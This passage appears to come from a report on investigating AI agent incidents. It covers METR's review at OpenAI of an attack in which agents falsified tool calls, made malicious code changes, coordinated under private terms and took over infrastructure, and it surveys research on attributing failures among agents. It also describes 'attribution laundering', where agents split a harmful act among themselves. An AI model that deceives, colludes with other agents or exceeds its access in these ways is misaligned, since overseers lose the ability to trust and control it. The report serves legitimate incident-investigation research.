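The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. After one summary did not make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious, METR asked a second analyst to review the case. The second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. In a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous". The agents' private terms, such as "poisoned" and "ResetNexus", caused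 further confusion.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, half-seriously called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". According to Mother Jones, he had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models.

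METR thinks that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI. Its counts of messages and writers are more reliable than its anecdotes because it could compare the board with the transcripts. Many of the anecdotes rest on one model's reading of one transcript.

Investigators can reduce the risk by using a second model from another developer, which also helps them estimate how many cases both models missed. Suppose one model finds 96 falsified calls and the other finds 80, with 72 in common. The second model found 75% of the first model's cases, so its 80 cases are probably about 75% of the total, which would be about 107. Together the models found 104, so both probably missed about three. If both models tend to overlook the same subtle cases, the true total is higher.

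Hugging Face first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours, work that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. METR ran into similar safeguards at OpenAI, which switched them off for the investigation. An operator should therefore test a model on its own hardware, with realistic attack records, before an incident occurs.

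### Investigating on the operator's terms

Shortly before it began work at OpenAI, METR published a list of what it thought independent investigators need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it, with what METR had at OpenAI.

| What METR says investigators need | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
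| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them supplied on the third visit; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

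The New York Times reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and let the researchers study the logs only in its offices. METR describes an agreement on seven questions, six of which closely matched those it had proposed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix the problems.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the newspaper that the investigation arguably missed the most important part, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that outside experts get access to nuclear and aviation systems despite those industries' trade secrets, so AI companies could grant access too. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would use the experience to better support future investigations.

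OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. It redacted non-public information, commented on several drafts, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts, though METR's private report had more than 100. METR took no payment apart from the credits, but it acknowledges worrying that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

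The changes in METR's findings over three visits are good evidence that the limits mattered. After the first two-day visit, METR could not draw confident conclusions. After the second, it had transcripts for only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, it learned about the successful falsification and much of how the agents had organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR back twice, but under the original plan METR would have left after two days without finding the falsified tool calls.

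### Finding the responsible agent and step

Researchers have tested whether AI models can identify the agent and step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual starting point, Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures by 127 agent teams. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step where a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best AI methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

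Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find the step that caused a run to fail. To label failed runs, they had another model correct one step at a time, from the start, until a rerun succeeded. They also corrupted one step in each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause. This gave them more than 2,000 examples.

Most of Who&When's logs lack the inputs that each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that this makes at least 21% of the dataset's failures impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 failures with full inputs, outputs, tool records and system descriptions, then tested how attribution accuracy changed when they removed some of this information.

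| Test | Method | Did it have the task's correct answer? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best original results | Average of with and without | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | AgenTracer | No | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 51.1% | 38.8% |
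| Who&When, automatically built teams | AgenTracer | No | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' failures | AI agent with outputs only | Yes | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues' failures | AI agent with full traces | Yes | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' failures | AI agent with full traces and reruns | Yes | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, which is the 76% relative increase that Chen and colleagues headline. Removing only the agents' inputs cut step accuracy from 30% to 19%, a larger drop than removing the system descriptions caused. This is good experimental support for recording what each agent's model received.

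Even with full traces, the AI agent named the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes strong models' step accuracy as low in its October review of earlier work. The test cases are also short. For 175 of Chen and colleagues' failure cases, *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 possible steps per failure and a maximum of 59, far fewer than in the July transcripts. Investigators can use such tools to decide what to read first, but should not rely on them to assign fault.

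The correct labels are partly a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues' experts agreed only moderately well on the decisive step before they discussed their differences, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The labels also depend on the rules, which treat a later agent's step as decisive if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. In the filter order, the planner would be responsible if the buyer only carries out instructions, but the buyer would be responsible if its job includes checking units.

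Many failures have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that reruns could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. In another set of 143 runs, 81.1% had more than one labelled error. On part of Who&When, the best original method did worse than always choosing the last step, although some later methods clearly beat such simple rules.

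### Testing a cause by rerunning the agents

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a transcript cannot separate a failure's cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They found that replies from online services carried 84.9% of successful attacks in ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents. But 84.6% of the labelled test cases used such replies to deliver the attack, so the high share of successes does not show that these replies are especially dangerous.

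To test a suspected cause, investigators can restore an agent to an earlier moment, change one thing and let it continue. For the filter order, they could restore the buyer to just before it read the planner's instruction, then run it 20 times with the original instruction and 20 times with "boxes of ten" added. They would replace the supplier's system with recorded or simulated replies so that no real order goes out. If the buyer orders four boxes in 19 of the changed runs and 40 in 18 of the unchanged ones, the missing box size probably caused the mistake.

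Restoring the earlier moment exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of an AI model. The restored copies had identical hashes, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 continuations matched.

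The faulty copies had always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Investigators should first compare an unchanged rerun with the original log. The differences never changed the final score in this test, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure what effect such differences have on a real model.

*Repairs for Whom?* (2026) shows that the best step to correct depends on which model does the rerun. In a simulated online shop, correcting an agent at the steps that worked best for it raised its score by 0.17, while correcting it at the steps that worked best for another model raised its score by 0.10. Rerunning the July attack with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would therefore reveal little about why the internal model's agents joined it.

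Software can automate such tests. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures how much the chance of failure changes, but its validation used only artificial examples with known causes. Du and Chen tested their method on a team of agents solving maths problems and in a simulated robot facility, where exact reruns gave the correct share of responsibility for each robot.

### When any one of three agents would have been enough

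Even a perfect log and exact reruns may not settle who was responsible. Suppose the company adds three checking agents, and its payment system releases an order as soon as any one of them approves it. All three approve the order for 400 filters. Under the usual "but for" test, an agent caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without its action. If any one of the three had withheld its approval, the system would still have released the order because the other two approved it, so under this test none of them caused the harm.

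Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* bases an agent's responsibility for an outcome on *k*, the smallest number of changes to other agents' actions that would make the outcome depend on that agent. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1).

The order's release depends on the first checking agent alone if both of the other agents' approvals are changed to refusals. Changing only the second agent's approval is not enough, because the third approval still releases the order. So *k* is 2, and the first agent's degree of responsibility is 1/3. The other two agents each have the same degree of responsibility, by the same reasoning.

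| Approvals needed, when all three agents approve | Other approvals to change | Each agent's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

The degrees add up to 1 in the first row but to 3 in the last, where any one of the agents could have stopped the order by itself. The degrees are therefore not shares of the blame or the damages.

In the original filter order, the planner and the buyer might both have a degree of responsibility of 1, if the planner could have prevented the mistake by including the box size and the buyer could have prevented it by asking. But only the planner had read the box size. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent could have expected from what it knew, or should have known, before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has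 live bullets, but none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. To apply this to agents, investigators need a record of what each one had read.

The method requires investigators to know how the outcome depended on every action. This is easy to work out when there is a written approval rule, but much harder when 700 agents are attacking a company. The method also ignores intentions, so it can't determine who is morally responsible.

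### HANSARD's graded attribution

Sardianos and colleagues worry that agents could exploit the "but for" test by splitting a harmful act among interchangeable agents, which they call attribution laundering. Their design, HANSARD, would record model calls, tool calls, messages, memory writes and delegations outside the agents' reach. Investigators would then rerun the incident with particular agents removed, individually and together.

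For any group of agents, *v* is the drop in the probability of harm when the whole group is absent from the rerun. The "synergy residual" compares removing everyone at once with removing agents one at a time:

ρ = (*v* of all agents together − sum of *v* for each agent alone) ÷ *v* of all agents together

If any one approval releases the order, removing one checking agent has no effect and removing all three prevents the harm. So ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which indicates that the combination of agents produced the harm. If the order needs all three approvals, removing any one agent prevents the harm, and ρ = (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. If any two approvals are enough, ρ is also 1, the same as in the first case, though Chockler and Halpern's degree differs between the two.

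HANSARD doesn't use that degree because it relies on a later definition of causation by Halpern. That definition lets investigators hold other agents' actions as they were but not imagine different ones, so there are no changes to count. This works well for backups. Suppose only the first of three agents approved the order, and the other two would have approved it only if the first had refused. Holding those two to their recorded inaction shows that the first agent was a cause, and HANSARD reports that it had to hold two agents fixed.

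When all three agents approved, removing one approval and holding the others fixed leaves two in place, so the search finds no individual cause. HANSARD would still report ρ = 1 and give each agent a third of the responsibility. It calculates these shares with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of removing an agent over every possible order of removing them all. It then assesses accountability separately, by identifying which people or organisations could have foreseen the harm and intervened.

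HANSARD also limits what investigators may claim from each level of evidence:

| Level | Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log with proof that no recorded channel has gaps | What the log recorded |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns with stated uncertainty | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, plus independent recorders in other organisations | Which person or organisation was behind it |

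Separating these claims is useful, but the scheme is too strict about unsealed records. The July transcripts had no seals that METR could check, so all of METR's findings would count as hypotheses, even though METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages through two separate records. The proof for E1 relies on gaps in the entry numbers, so it misses any message that the recorder never numbered, as does Emirdag's format.

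Nobody has tested HANSARD as a whole. Sardianos and colleagues describe it as "an architecture, not a system" and report no experiments. They have not established which values of ρ should cause concern, and agents that a company duplicates for reliability would look the same as agents that split a harmful act among themselves. Reruns may also be impossible if a provider changes its model without notice, in which case Sardianos and colleagues recommend that investigators make no claim about the cause.
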